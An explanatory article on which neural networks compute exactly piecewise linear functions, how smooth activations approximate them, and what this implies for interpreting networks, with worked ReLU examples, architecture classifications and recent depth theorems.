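# Which neural networks compute or approximate piecewise linear functions, and what that means for explaining them

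## What does it mean for a network to compute a piecewise linear function?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, into another, such as a score for each object that the photograph might show. Training adjusts the constants in small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. Because no engineer chooses these constants individually, and a network may have millions or billions of them, researchers look for ways to explain what a trained network does.

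A large family of networks computes functions that are exactly piecewise linear, and an explanation of such a network can start from this fact. The space of possible inputs divides into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the output follows a formula like those used for straight lines and planes in school algebra. The simplest networks in this family only alternate layers with an activation function.

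A layer multiplies a vector x (an ordered list of numbers) by a matrix W and adds a vector b. The entries of W are the layer's weights, and the entries of b are its biases. Each row of W and the corresponding entry of b make up a unit, or neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and adds its bias. A function of the form Wx + b is an affine map. Mathematicians call such a map linear only when b = 0, but the literature on neural networks mostly uses "piecewise linear" to mean "piecewise affine".

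A sequence of affine layers, however long, computes a single affine map. For example, feeding W_1 x + b_1 into a second layer gives W_2 W_1 x + W_2 b_1 + b_2, which is also affine in x. Networks therefore pass each unit's sum through an activation function, a fixed function that is not affine. One of the most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is "on" if its sum is positive, in which case ReLU leaves the sum unchanged, and "off" otherwise, in which case ReLU outputs zero. The graph of ReLU is two straight half-lines that meet in a kink, and a ReLU network can differ from a single affine map only because of the kinks in its units.

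### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)

y = 2·h1 - 3·h2 + 0.5

The unit h1 is on where x1 + x2 exceeds 1, and h2 is on where x1 exceeds x2. The record of which units are on and which are off for a given input is its activation pattern. For a known pattern, each ReLU amounts either to copying the sum or to writing zero, so the output reduces to an affine formula. Two units allow four patterns:

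| Units on | Inputs with this pattern | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | -x1 + 5·x2 - 1.5 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 - 1.5 |
| h2 only | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | -3·x1 + 3·x2 + 0.5 |
| neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0.5 |

We can check this with the input (2, 1). The two sums are 2 and 1, so both units are on, and the network outputs 2·2 - 3·1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The formula for that pattern also gives -2 + 5 - 1.5 = 1.5.

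Each row of the table describes one linear region, a largest connected piece of input space on which the network computes a single affine map. This affine map is called the local map. At (2, 1), it consists of the matrix (-1, 5) and the offset -1.5. The lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2 cut the plane into four wedges that meet at the point (0.5, 0.5).

The formulas for neighbouring regions agree along their shared edge. On the line x1 = x2, for instance, the formula for both units on and the formula for h1 alone both give 4·x1 - 1.5. The graph therefore has creases but no jumps. In general, ReLU networks represent functions that are continuous and exactly piecewise linear (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*).

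### The general formula

Larger networks need matrix notation. Suppose a network has L layers, and let D_l be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer l that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For the input in question, applying ReLU to the layer's sums gives the same result as multiplying them by D_l. The network's output is therefore

W_L D_(L-1) (W_(L-1) ... D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) ... + b_(L-1)) + b_L

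and multiplying out the brackets leaves Ax + c, where

A = W_L D_(L-1) W_(L-1) ... D_1 W_1

c = b_L + W_L D_(L-1) b_(L-1) + ... + W_L D_(L-1) W_(L-1) ... W_2 D_1 b_1

A is the local matrix and c is the offset. Each bias passes through the later layers just as the input does, and the zeros in the matrices D_l remove the contributions of units that are off. In the worked network, W_1 has rows (1, 1) and (1, -1), b_1 is (-1, 0), W_2 is (2, -3) and b_2 is 0.5. With both units on, D_1 is the identity, so A = (2 - 3, 2 + 3) = (-1, 5) and c = 0.5 - 2 = -1.5. When only h2 is off, the second diagonal entry of D_1 is zero, so A = (2, 2) and c is still -1.5, as in the table.

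*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) derives this closed form for any piecewise linear activation. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) writes out the same expansion for activations with two slopes, including ReLU. The networks in the 2018 paper are classifiers that end with a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into probabilities, so only the map from inputs to scores is piecewise linear.

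In practice nobody has to multiply the matrices by hand. Inside a region the local matrix is the network's Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input, as Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out. Software for training networks computes derivatives anyway. The offset then follows by subtraction: at (2, 1) the output is 1.5, the matrix times the input is 3, and the difference is -1.5. (On a boundary between regions the derivative does not exist, but the neighbouring maps give the same output there.)

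### Polytopes and bent boundaries

The inputs that share an activation pattern form a polytope, a flat-sided convex set defined by linear inequalities. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Some authors use "polytope" only for bounded sets, which would exclude the unbounded wedges in the example.

The proof goes layer by layer. In the first hidden layer, each unit's sum is an affine function of the input, so the conditions for the unit to be on or off are both linear inequalities. With the first layer's on/off pattern fixed, that layer acts as an affine map. Every sum in the second layer is then also an affine function of the original input, and the on/off conditions there are linear inequalities too. The same argument applies to each remaining layer. This gives one inequality per hidden unit, the same count as in *Robustness Certificates Against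 Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019). *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves convexity for every piecewise linear activation, not only for ReLU.

Some patterns correspond to no input. Sattelberg and colleagues describe a network whose two units receive the sums x1 + x2 + 1 and x1 + x2. The smaller sum cannot be positive while the larger one is negative, so one of the four patterns never occurs. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street gives an example of a single layer of eight units with two inputs, where only 37 of the 256 patterns can occur.

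Units in later layers have boundaries with more complicated shapes, as a small addition to the worked network shows. Suppose we add a second hidden layer with a single unit, h3 = ReLU(2·h1 - 3·h2 + 0.5), and make h3 the new output. This unit switches where the old output y equals zero. When only h2 is on, that happens along the line x2 = x1 - 1/6. When h1 and h2 are both on, it happens along the line x2 = 0.2·x1 + 0.3. In the other two regions y is at least 0.5, so h3 has no boundary there. The two pieces meet at (7/12, 5/12), which lies on the boundary of h1, x1 + x2 = 1. The boundary of h3 therefore bends where h1 switches on. Its slope drops from 1 to 0.2 because the sum inside h3 gains the term 2·(x1 + x2 - 1).

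The condition 2·h1 - 3·h2 + 0.5 = 0 is a straight line in terms of h1 and h2, but it can bend when plotted in terms of the original inputs. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) defines a bent hyperplane as the set of inputs that the earlier layers map onto a later unit's flat boundary. (A hyperplane generalizes a line in the plane to spaces of any dimension.) Hanin and Rolnick prove that inside each polytope of the preceding layers the boundary coincides with a single flat hyperplane, so it can bend only where it meets an earlier boundary. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) add the converse, that the boundary bends at every such crossing, provided that neighbouring activation patterns never share the same affine map. Both results hold except for a set of weight settings that random weights would hit with probability zero.

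That proviso matters in the enlarged network. Everywhere below the bent line, h3 is off and the output is zero, whether or not h1 is on. Two activation patterns, and so two polytopes, share one affine map and together form one linear region. Hanin and Rolnick identify this situation, in which ReLU sets a whole layer to zero, as one way that linear regions and polytopes can differ. They find that for typical weights, most polytopes do have their own map.

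Merged regions need not be convex either. Stargalla and colleagues give the example of a network with six hidden units that computes max(-x2, min(0, -x1)). The function has three linear regions, and the one with the formula -x2 is not convex, because it fills 225 of the 360 degrees around the origin. Dividing the plane into convex pieces on which the function is affine takes at least four pieces. The network has seven activation patterns, five of which cover an area and two of which occur only on half-lines. Papers have used each of these counts as "the number of linear regions". Stargalla and colleagues list six definitions that disagree and trace several small errors in published papers to confusing them. Linear regions, defined as the largest connected pieces with one affine map, depend only on the function, while activation patterns also depend on the units that compute it, and this is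 the difference that matters most for explanation.

### Three things that "explaining a network" can mean

An explanation of a network may account for one output, describe the whole function, or identify the parts and steps by which the network computes it. Piecewise linearity may help with one of these and be of little use for another.

The local map gives the network's exact output for every input in its polytope, but it may not meet a stricter definition of a local explanation. At (2, 1), for example, the output is -1 times 2, plus 5 times 1, minus 1.5, which equals 1.5. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation as a model that has low complexity and approximates the network well within a set distance of the chosen input. The polytope may not extend that far, and the map is not guaranteed to be accurate outside it. The map may also be complex.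 Chu and colleagues tested their method on images of clothing with 784 pixels each, so a local map for such an image has 784 coefficients per class.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* requires a global explanation to meet the same two conditions over the whole range of inputs that matter for the task. For the two-unit network, the table with its four rows is a complete description. No single row is enough, because the coefficient of x1 is -1, 2, -3 or 0 depending on the region. Someone who had examined only the input (2, 1) would conclude that raising x1 lowers the output, and would be wrong about the input (0, 2). Chu and colleagues likewise write that interpreting results one instance at a time is far from understanding a network's overall behaviour. They instead offer the full set of polytopes with their local maps, which is in effect a larger version of the table and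 may be very long.

We can also describe a network by its parts and steps. In the worked network, h1 measures how far the sum of the inputs exceeds 1, and h2 measures how far x1 exceeds x2. The output adds twice h1 and subtracts three times h2. This description is shorter than the table and shows why the four formulas belong together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for causal accounts of a network's inner workings, want descriptions of this kind for trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for them. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's.

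A rewriting of the example shows how far the two standards can diverge. For any number z, ReLU(z) equals z + ReLU(-z). Using this identity on both units turns the output into

y = (-x1 + 5·x2 - 1.5) + 2·ReLU(1 - x1 - x2) - 3·ReLU(x2 - x1)

A network with four hidden units can compute this formula. Two units compute the ReLUs in the formula, and the other two carry t = -x1 + 5·x2 through the hidden layer as ReLU(t) - ReLU(-t). This network has the same outputs, linear regions and local maps as the original, but the two units that compute the formula's ReLUs are off wherever their counterparts in the original are on. A complete and correct list of regions and local maps therefore fits both networks equally well, and can't be used to tell which of the two computations a network performs.

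We can sometimes recover a network from the function it computes. Rolnick and Körding prove that the boundaries between regions often determine the architecture and all hidden weights and biases, up to the order and scale of the units. Their proof requires that neighbouring patterns have different affine maps and that the boundaries of connected units cross. The four-unit network fails the first condition because the function has no crease where ReLU(t) and ReLU(-t) switch. In experiments, they reconstructed the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, using only the outputs on inputs they chose.

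Someone who already has the network, however, learns nothing new from recovering its weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers know every weight and can compute the output for any input, yet still struggle to understand the network. They argue that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally not its neurons or parameters, and that researchers have to posit and discover these variables. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) likewise notes that neurons and other obvious components often don't correspond to meaningful roles, which is why researchers increasingly look for more distributed or coarser units. An activation pattern records which individual neurons are active, so if neurons are the wrong units, even an exact pattern does not by itself identify the right ones.

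## Which architectures are exactly piecewise linear?

Whether a network is exactly piecewise linear depends on the operations it uses, and a few rules cover most cases. If f and g are continuous piecewise linear functions, so are their sum, their maximum and their composition g(f(x)). The pieces of f and g overlap in finitely many regions, and both functions are affine on each region, so their sum is too. The maximum is affine on each part of a region after the region is split along the flat boundary where f equals g. For the composition, the inputs in one piece of f that f sends into a particular piece of g form a flat-sided set. On that set, the composition is one affine map followed by another, which is also affine. The minimum is continuous piecewise linear as well, because min(f, g) = -max(-f, -g).

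Products, quotients, exponentials and squares generally destroy piecewise linearity. The function x is affine, but x·x, 1/x and e^x are curved on every interval. Multiplying by a constant preserves piecewise linearity. Multiplying by a factor that is constant on each piece also keeps the function affine on each piece, but it may introduce a jump where the factor changes. ReLU is such a product, since it multiplies its input z by 1 when z is positive and by 0 otherwise. It has no jump only because z is zero where the factor changes.

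| Layer or operation | Exactly piecewise linear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | Yes | It is an affine map |
| Convolution | Yes | It is an affine map that reuses the same few weights at every position |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value | Yes | The graph is two half-lines that meet |
| Maxout unit | Yes | It takes the maximum of several affine functions |
| Max pooling | Yes | It takes the maximum over a small block of values |
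| Average pooling | Yes | It is a sum with fixed weights |
| Residual connection | Yes | It adds a layer's input to a later output |
| Batch normalisation, in use | Yes | It shifts and scales by fixed numbers |
| Batch normalisation, in training | No | It divides by a spread that depends on the inputs |
| ReLU recurrent network, fixed number of steps | Yes | It composes the same layer with itself |
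| Graph network with sum or max aggregation | Yes, on a fixed graph with ReLU-like units | It takes sums or maxima over neighbouring nodes |
| Squared ReLU | No | It squares |
| ReLU-gated layer | No | It multiplies two functions of the input |
| Layer normalisation | No | It divides by a spread that depends on the input |
| JumpReLU | Only if jumps are allowed | Its output jumps at a threshold |
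| Top-k expert routing | At best with jumps | The choice of sub-networks changes abruptly |
| Softmax attention | No | It exponentiates, divides and multiplies |

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small slope, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. During training, batch normalisation rescales a unit's sum using its mean and spread over a batch of examples, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. After training, the network uses stored values of the mean and spread, and the operation reduces to an affine map, as Wei and colleagues note. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk, 2020) shows that dropout, which switches off random units during training, turns one network into a finite collection of piecewise linear networks, one for each set of dropped units.

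A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and feeds its hidden state back into itself. If it has m ReLU units and runs for T steps, it behaves like a network with T hidden layers and m·T ReLUs, each either on or off, that takes the whole sequence as input. It therefore computes a piecewise linear function for each sequence length, but if the length is unlimited, no single finite list of pieces covers every sequence.

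A graph network passes information along the edges of a graph, such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule. For a fixed graph, summing over a node's neighbours is an affine operation, so it preserves piecewise linearity. This fails if the network computes the edge weights from the node values, because it then multiplies two functions of the input.

### Near misses

Squared ReLU outputs max(0, z)². After one such layer the network is quadratic on each piece, and after L layers it can be a polynomial of degree 2^L. The pieces also stop being polytopes. For example, if a unit in the second layer receives ReLU(x1)² + ReLU(x2)² - 1, its boundary is a quarter of a circle where x1 and x2 are both positive.

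A ReLU-gated layer computes ReLU(Wx) and Vx and multiplies them entry by entry. If W and V are equal, the result is squared ReLU. Gated layers in language models usually use a smooth activation instead of ReLU, as in SwiGLU, which multiplies SiLU(Wx) by Vx. Replacing the smooth activation with ReLU would not make such a layer piecewise linear, because the layer would still multiply two terms that depend on x.

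Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, both computed from the current input. Unlike batch normalisation, it does this at inference as well as in training, so it has no stored mean or standard deviation to absorb into a neighbouring layer.

JumpReLU outputs z when z exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1, the output is 0 at z = 1 and just over 1 immediately above it. A network with this activation still applies one affine map per activation pattern, but neighbouring maps give different values at the boundary. Expert routing can cause even larger jumps. A router scores several sub-networks, called experts, and sends the input to the k highest-scoring ones. When a small change in the input changes which experts are selected, the output can jump to an unrelated value. If the router only selects experts, and the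 experts are piecewise linear, the whole network is piecewise linear with jumps. Routers commonly also multiply each expert's output by a weight that depends on the input, and the network is then no longer piecewise linear, even if jumps are allowed.

Some Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are exactly piecewise linear. These networks apply a learned function of one variable on each connection and add the results at each unit. The learned functions are splines, which are polynomials joined end to end. If the splines are first-degree, each connection applies a continuous piecewise linear function, and so the whole network is piecewise linear, because sums and compositions of such functions are also continuous and piecewise linear. The original design is not piecewise linear, because it used cubic splines and added a SiLU term to each.

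### Which well-known models qualify?

Many standard image classifiers are exactly piecewise linear up to their class scores, but the final softmax is not. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, analyses trained copies of ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet as networks that are affine around almost every input. ResNet adds a block's input to its output, DenseNet passes the outputs of earlier layers to many later ones, and GoogLeNet runs several branches in parallel. These designs all preserve piecewise linearity, because adding or concatenating piecewise linear functions gives another piecewise linear function. Armenta represents max pooling as a matrix that selects the largest entry and stays constant around the input.

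Two versions of the same model can differ in whether they are piecewise linear. AlexNet, the image classifier that did much to popularise ReLU, originally included a step called local response normalisation, which divides each value by a measure of the activity around it. This division makes the original network not piecewise linear. Some later implementations omit the step and are piecewise linear.

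Image generators, which turn a short random vector into an image, are also piecewise linear if all their layers are. Balestriero and colleagues show that such a generator divides the space of random vectors into polytopes and maps each one onto a flat patch in the space of images. All the images it can produce lie on a surface made of these patches.

Mainstream language models are not exactly piecewise linear, because they use softmax attention and normalisation by division, regardless of their activation function. Their other layers generally aren't piecewise linear either. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, two families of open-weight models from 2025, use versions of SwiGLU, which is both smooth and gated. Nvidia's Nemotron-H, from the same year, uses squared ReLU. Its units are exactly off for part of the input space, as in a ReLU network, but they square their input on the rest. A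 piecewise linear description of any of these models is either an approximation or a description of a modified network.

### Each layer as a maximum of affine maps

The table classifies layers one by one, but most of the layers that qualify have a common form. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, call it a max-affine spline operator. Such an operator takes an input x, computes R affine maps of it and keeps the largest value in each coordinate:

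max over r = 1, ..., R of (A_r x + b_r)

A ReLU layer with weights W and biases b has R = 2, and its two maps are Wx + b and zero. For leaky ReLU with a slope s between 0 and 1, the second map is s(Wx + b), and for the absolute value it is -(Wx + b). Max pooling over blocks of four pixels has R = 4, and each A_r selects one pixel from every block. A residual connection around a ReLU layer also fits, because x + max(Wx + b, 0) equals max(x + Wx + b, x).

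In this form, the affine functions determine the pieces, because each piece is the set of inputs for which a given function has the largest value. Training that changes the functions' slopes and offsets therefore also moves the boundaries between pieces. In most other uses of splines, someone has to choose the pieces and the formulas separately. Balestriero and Baraniuk regard the automatic adjustment of boundaries as the form's main practical advantage over earlier spline methods, which had to optimise the boundaries as well.

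A maximum of affine functions is always convex, meaning that a line segment between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Conversely, every convex piecewise linear function is a maximum of affine functions. An activation that clips its input z to the range from 0 to 1 is not convex, so a single maximum of affine functions cannot compute it. Two ReLUs can, because the clipped value equals ReLU(z) - ReLU(z - 1).

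A whole network can compute non-convex functions, because a later layer can apply negative weights to an earlier layer's outputs. In the previous section's example, the output y = 2·h1 - 3·h2 + 0.5 bends upwards where h1 switches on and downwards where h2 does. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a composition of just two such operators can approximate an arbitrary operator.

### Each network as a difference of two convex functions

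The same networks can also be described as a whole using tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics that replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with addition, so division becomes subtraction. A tropical polynomial is a maximum of affine functions, and a tropical rational function, the quotient of two tropical polynomials, is an ordinary difference between two such maxima. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2018 that neural networks with piecewise linear activations are equivalent to tropical rational functions, and *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (Joyce and Verschelde, 2025) builds on that theorem.

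The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Suppose a layer's output is F - G, where F and G are both convex. Split the next weight matrix A into A+ - A-, where A+ holds the positive weights and A- the absolute values of the negative ones. The next layer's sums are then H - G', with

H = A+ F + A- G + b

G' = A+ G + A- F

and applying ReLU gives

max(H - G', 0) = max(H, G') - G'

H and G' are both sums of convex functions with non-negative weights, so they are convex, and so is their maximum. The output is therefore again a difference of two convex functions, and the same argument applies to the next layer. Zhang and colleagues require integer weights because an exponent in tropical arithmetic counts repeated additions, but the split into convex functions works for any real weights. Joyce and Verschelde extend the procedure to skip connections, which only add further terms to a layer's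 input.

The enlarged worked network, whose output is h3 = ReLU(2·h1 - 3·h2 + 0.5), shows the result. Here H is 2·h1 + 0.5 and G' is 3·h2. Writing out h1 and h2 and dropping a term that can never be the largest gives

h3 = max(0.5, 2·x1 + 2·x2 - 1.5, 3·x1 - 3·x2) - max(0, 3·x1 - 3·x2)

This expression uses two maxima in place of three ReLU units in two layers. At the input (2, 1) it equals 4.5 - 3 = 1.5, the same value as before.

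Each of the two maxima is a maxout unit. *Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) uses the fact that every continuous piecewise linear function is a difference of two convex ones to show that a network can compute any such function exactly by subtracting one maxout unit from another. Two maxout units can also approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired, because piecewise linear functions can. The number of affine functions needed inside each unit generally grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. Goodfellow and colleagues did not use this two-unit design for their own classifiers. Their best network for handwritten digits had three convolutional maxout layers and misclassified 0.45% of the test images.

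The split into two convex parts is not unique, because adding the same convex function to both leaves their difference unchanged. Adding |x1| to both, for example, can make x1 look important in a function that does not depend on it. The decomposition is useful for computing regions and proving theorems, but a reader would need a reason to prefer one split over the others before using the parts as evidence for and against an output, or to judge what an input contributes.

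### Every continuous piecewise linear function is a ReLU network

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora et al., 2016) proves the converse, that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network. This matters for explanation because a ReLU network could be computing any of these functions, so we can infer almost nothing about what it has learned from piecewise linearity alone.

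The proof uses an earlier theorem by Wang and Sun that any continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a finite sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 affine functions. The network therefore only needs to compute these maxima and add or subtract them. For two numbers, one hidden layer with three ReLU units is enough, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a - b) and b = ReLU(b) - ReLU(-b). For more numbers, the network can compare them in pairs and keep the larger of each pair, repeating this with one hidden layer per round until one number is left. This takes log2(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, which is ten for functions of a 784-pixel image.

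In *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no network could be shallower than the tournament, however wide its layers. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved this in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) by finding a network that computes the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three. From it they derived a general bound of ⌈log₃(n − 1)⌉ + 1 hidden layers for n inputs, which lowers the figure for 784 inputs from ten to eight.

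*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, an October 2026 preprint by Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, proves that two hidden layers suffice for every continuous piecewise linear function, whatever the number of inputs n. The result is very new but has unusually good support for a preprint, which contains two different proofs. An AI system, Claude Code, translated one of them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and the human authors verified that the Lean definitions and statements were the intended ones. The preprint also lists two concurrent proofs by other researchers.

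A network with one hidden layer cannot compute every piecewise linear function of two or more inputs. For example, the graph of max(0, x1, x2) has three creases, each of which starts at the origin and extends in one direction. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit produces a crease along an entire straight line, with the same change of slope throughout, so no sum of these units can have a crease that ends. A second hidden layer makes the function possible because its creases can bend where they meet those from the first layer.

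To see how two layers can handle the maximum of any number of inputs, it helps to translate the problem into geometry. A maximum of linear functions corresponds to a polytope whose corners are the functions' coefficient vectors. The maximum of n separate numbers corresponds to a simplex, the family of shapes that begins with the triangle and the tetrahedron. One hidden layer can only build shapes that are sums of line segments, such as parallelograms and their higher-dimensional relatives, and formal differences of these. A second layer can add an apex to such a shape and so build a pyramid. Brunck and colleagues show that a combination of pyramids, some counted positively and some negatively, equals the simplex up to shapes of lower dimension. These leftovers correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which the argument has already dealt with. In terms of functions, each pyramid is

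max(c·x, sum over i of max(a_i·x, b_i·x))

where the first hidden layer computes the inner maxima and the second computes the outer one.

The resulting networks can be enormous. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit construction with exact layer sizes. For three numbers, the two hidden layers have 7 and 5 units; for five numbers, 16 and 9,702; and for ten numbers, 56 and about 1.25 trillion. A tournament finds the largest of ten numbers with 31 units in four hidden layers. Zimmermann does not claim his construction is the smallest possible, and the known lower bounds on size are much smaller. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that for any fixed depth of at least two hidden layers, the size must grow faster than linearly with the number of inputs.

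The theorem allows weights to be any fractions, and the proof that uses explicit pyramids divides by n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. An earlier result by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert, which Brunck and colleagues restate, shows that networks whose weights are finite decimals need at least log3(n) hidden layers, rounded up, to compute the maximum of n numbers. Computers normally store weights as finite binary fractions, which are also finite decimals. A network with two hidden layers and weights stored this way therefore cannot compute the exact maximum of ten numbers, even if the arithmetic involves no rounding.

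These depth bounds apply only to exact representation. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) points out that a single hidden layer of unlimited width can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired. For piecewise linear functions of two inputs, *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025) proves that the number of parameters needed for exact representation grows at most in proportion to the number of pieces.

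The two-layer theorem guarantees that a deep ReLU network has a shallow equivalent with the same outputs, but the shallow network may be far harder to interpret. The tournament for ten numbers is easy to interpret because each group of units compares two candidates and passes on the larger. The equivalent network with two hidden layers gets the same answer by adding and subtracting a vast number of pyramids, and its intermediate results need not match any of the tournament's comparisons.

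## How well do piecewise linear functions approximate networks with smooth activations?

Piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, so every network with smooth activations is approximately piecewise linear on such a set. Describing a particular network this way is informative only if we also state the number of pieces, the range of inputs, and whether the slopes match as well as the values.

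Approximating a smooth function with affine pieces can take a very large number of them. Suppose we cut an n-dimensional input space into cells of width h and use the best affine map in each. The error is proportional to h² and the number of cells grows as 1/hⁿ, so halving the error multiplies the number of pieces by 2^(n/2). That factor is 2 for two inputs and about 10^118 for a 784-pixel image. This estimate assumes a function that curves in every direction, but a network's curvature comes only from its activation functions, if we leave aside attention and normalisation.

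### A single unit

The two most common smooth activations are the Gaussian error linear unit and the sigmoid linear unit:

GELU(x) = x·Φ(x)

SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ is the sigmoid function. Both rise from 0 to 1, so the two activations are close to zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones, like ReLU. In between, they dip slightly below zero and then curve upwards.

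*Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the distances of SiLU and GELU from ReLU. For SiLU, the distance is |x|/(1 + e^|x|), which peaks at about 0.278 where |x| is about 1.278. For GELU, it is |x|·(1 - Φ(|x|)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and it peaks at about 0.170 where |x| is about 0.75.

Scaling SiLU's input up and its output down by the same factor brings it closer to ReLU. Because ReLU(Kx) = K·ReLU(x) for any positive K, the distance between SiLU(Kx)/K and ReLU(x) is at most 0.278/K. A SiLU network can therefore approximate a ReLU network as closely as we like by using large weights before each unit and small ones after it. Zhang, Lu and Zhao (2024), in *Deep Network Approximation*, prove that on any bounded set it can do so without extra width or depth, and the same holds for GELU.

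The reverse is much harder. Ayena (2026), in *Approximation with SiLU Networks*, shows that three SiLU units in one hidden layer can approximate x² to any accuracy on a bounded interval. The trick is to shrink the input until the units operate only on the curved part of SiLU near zero, and then to magnify the result. One version, in which the third unit contributes nothing, is

200·(SiLU(0.1·x) + SiLU(-0.1·x))

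The formula stays within 0.001 of x² for x between -1 and 1. If we replace both SiLUs with ReLUs, it becomes 20·|x|, which equals 20 at x = 1 instead of about 1. Each ReLU is within 0.05 of the SiLU it replaces on this interval, but the output weights multiply the errors by 200. We therefore learn little about a trained network from the figure of 0.278 until we know how large the sums entering its units are and how much later layers magnify the units' outputs.

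### How many segments does a good fit need?

A piecewise linear function with more segments than ReLU's two can fit SiLU more closely. A segment of width h that joins two points on a curve with second derivative c differs from the curve by about c·h²/8 in the middle. SiLU's second derivative is largest at zero, where it equals 1/2. With k equal segments between -8 and 8, the error is therefore at most 16/k², which is 0.063 for 16 segments and 0.016 for 32. Outside that interval, SiLU is within 0.003 of the line y = 0 on the left and y = x on the right.

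Placing more segments where the curve bends most lowers the constant 16, but no placement improves on the 1/k² rate. With k segments, at least one must cover a stretch of the interval from -1 to 1 that is at least 2/k wide. SiLU is curved throughout that interval, so the error on that stretch is proportional to the square of its width.

The slopes of a piecewise linear approximation converge more slowly than its values. Across a segment of width h, the curve's slope changes by about c·h, where c is the size of its second derivative. The segment has only one slope, so it must be wrong by about half that change somewhere. Doubling the number of segments divides the error in value by four but the error in slope by only two.

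A deep ReLU network can produce many more bends than it has units, so it can beat this rate for a whole function, but fixing the depth still limits how fast the error can fall as width grows. For smooth functions of one variable, Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of M units falls no faster than 1/M², apart from logarithmic factors. With two hidden layers, the limit is 1/M⁴. Networks with smooth activations don't have these limits, which Liu and colleagues trace to the number of linear regions in a ReLU network. At fixed depth, that number grows only polynomially with width.

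### Fits in practice

Most published fits come from engineers who want to run transformers on small or low-power chips, where exponentials take a lot of computation. *PEANO-ViT* (Sadeghi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2024) approximates GELU with seven segments that meet at -3, -2.1, -0.75, 0, 0.5 and 3. Between -4 and 4, the mean squared error is 0.000265, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.016. Using ten segments reduces the mean squared error by a factor of 3.2, to 0.000083. It would fall by a factor of 4.2 if the typical error followed the 1/k² rate.

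We can also calculate from their formula that the seven-segment fit differs from GELU by at most 0.048, at an input of about -0.36, compared with 0.170 for ReLU. The fit's slope is off by as much as 0.27 just to the left of zero, where the segment's slope is 0.23 and GELU's is almost 0.5.

Sadeghi and colleagues tested their approximations on the image classification benchmark ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 81.85% to 81.35% for DeiT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, and from 85.15% to 84.83% for the larger ViT-L. These figures reflect approximations of GELU, softmax and layer normalisation together, as well as a switch to 16-bit arithmetic, so they don't isolate the effect of GELU. The models were also trained for two more passes through the data after the change. The results show that a network with a seven-segment GELU can classify about as well as the original, but not that it computes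 nearly the same function, which an explanation of the original would require.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation*, fit GELU with just three ReLUs:

-0.0492·ReLU(x + 3.186) + 1.098·ReLU(x + 0.001) - 0.0488·ReLU(x - 3.191)

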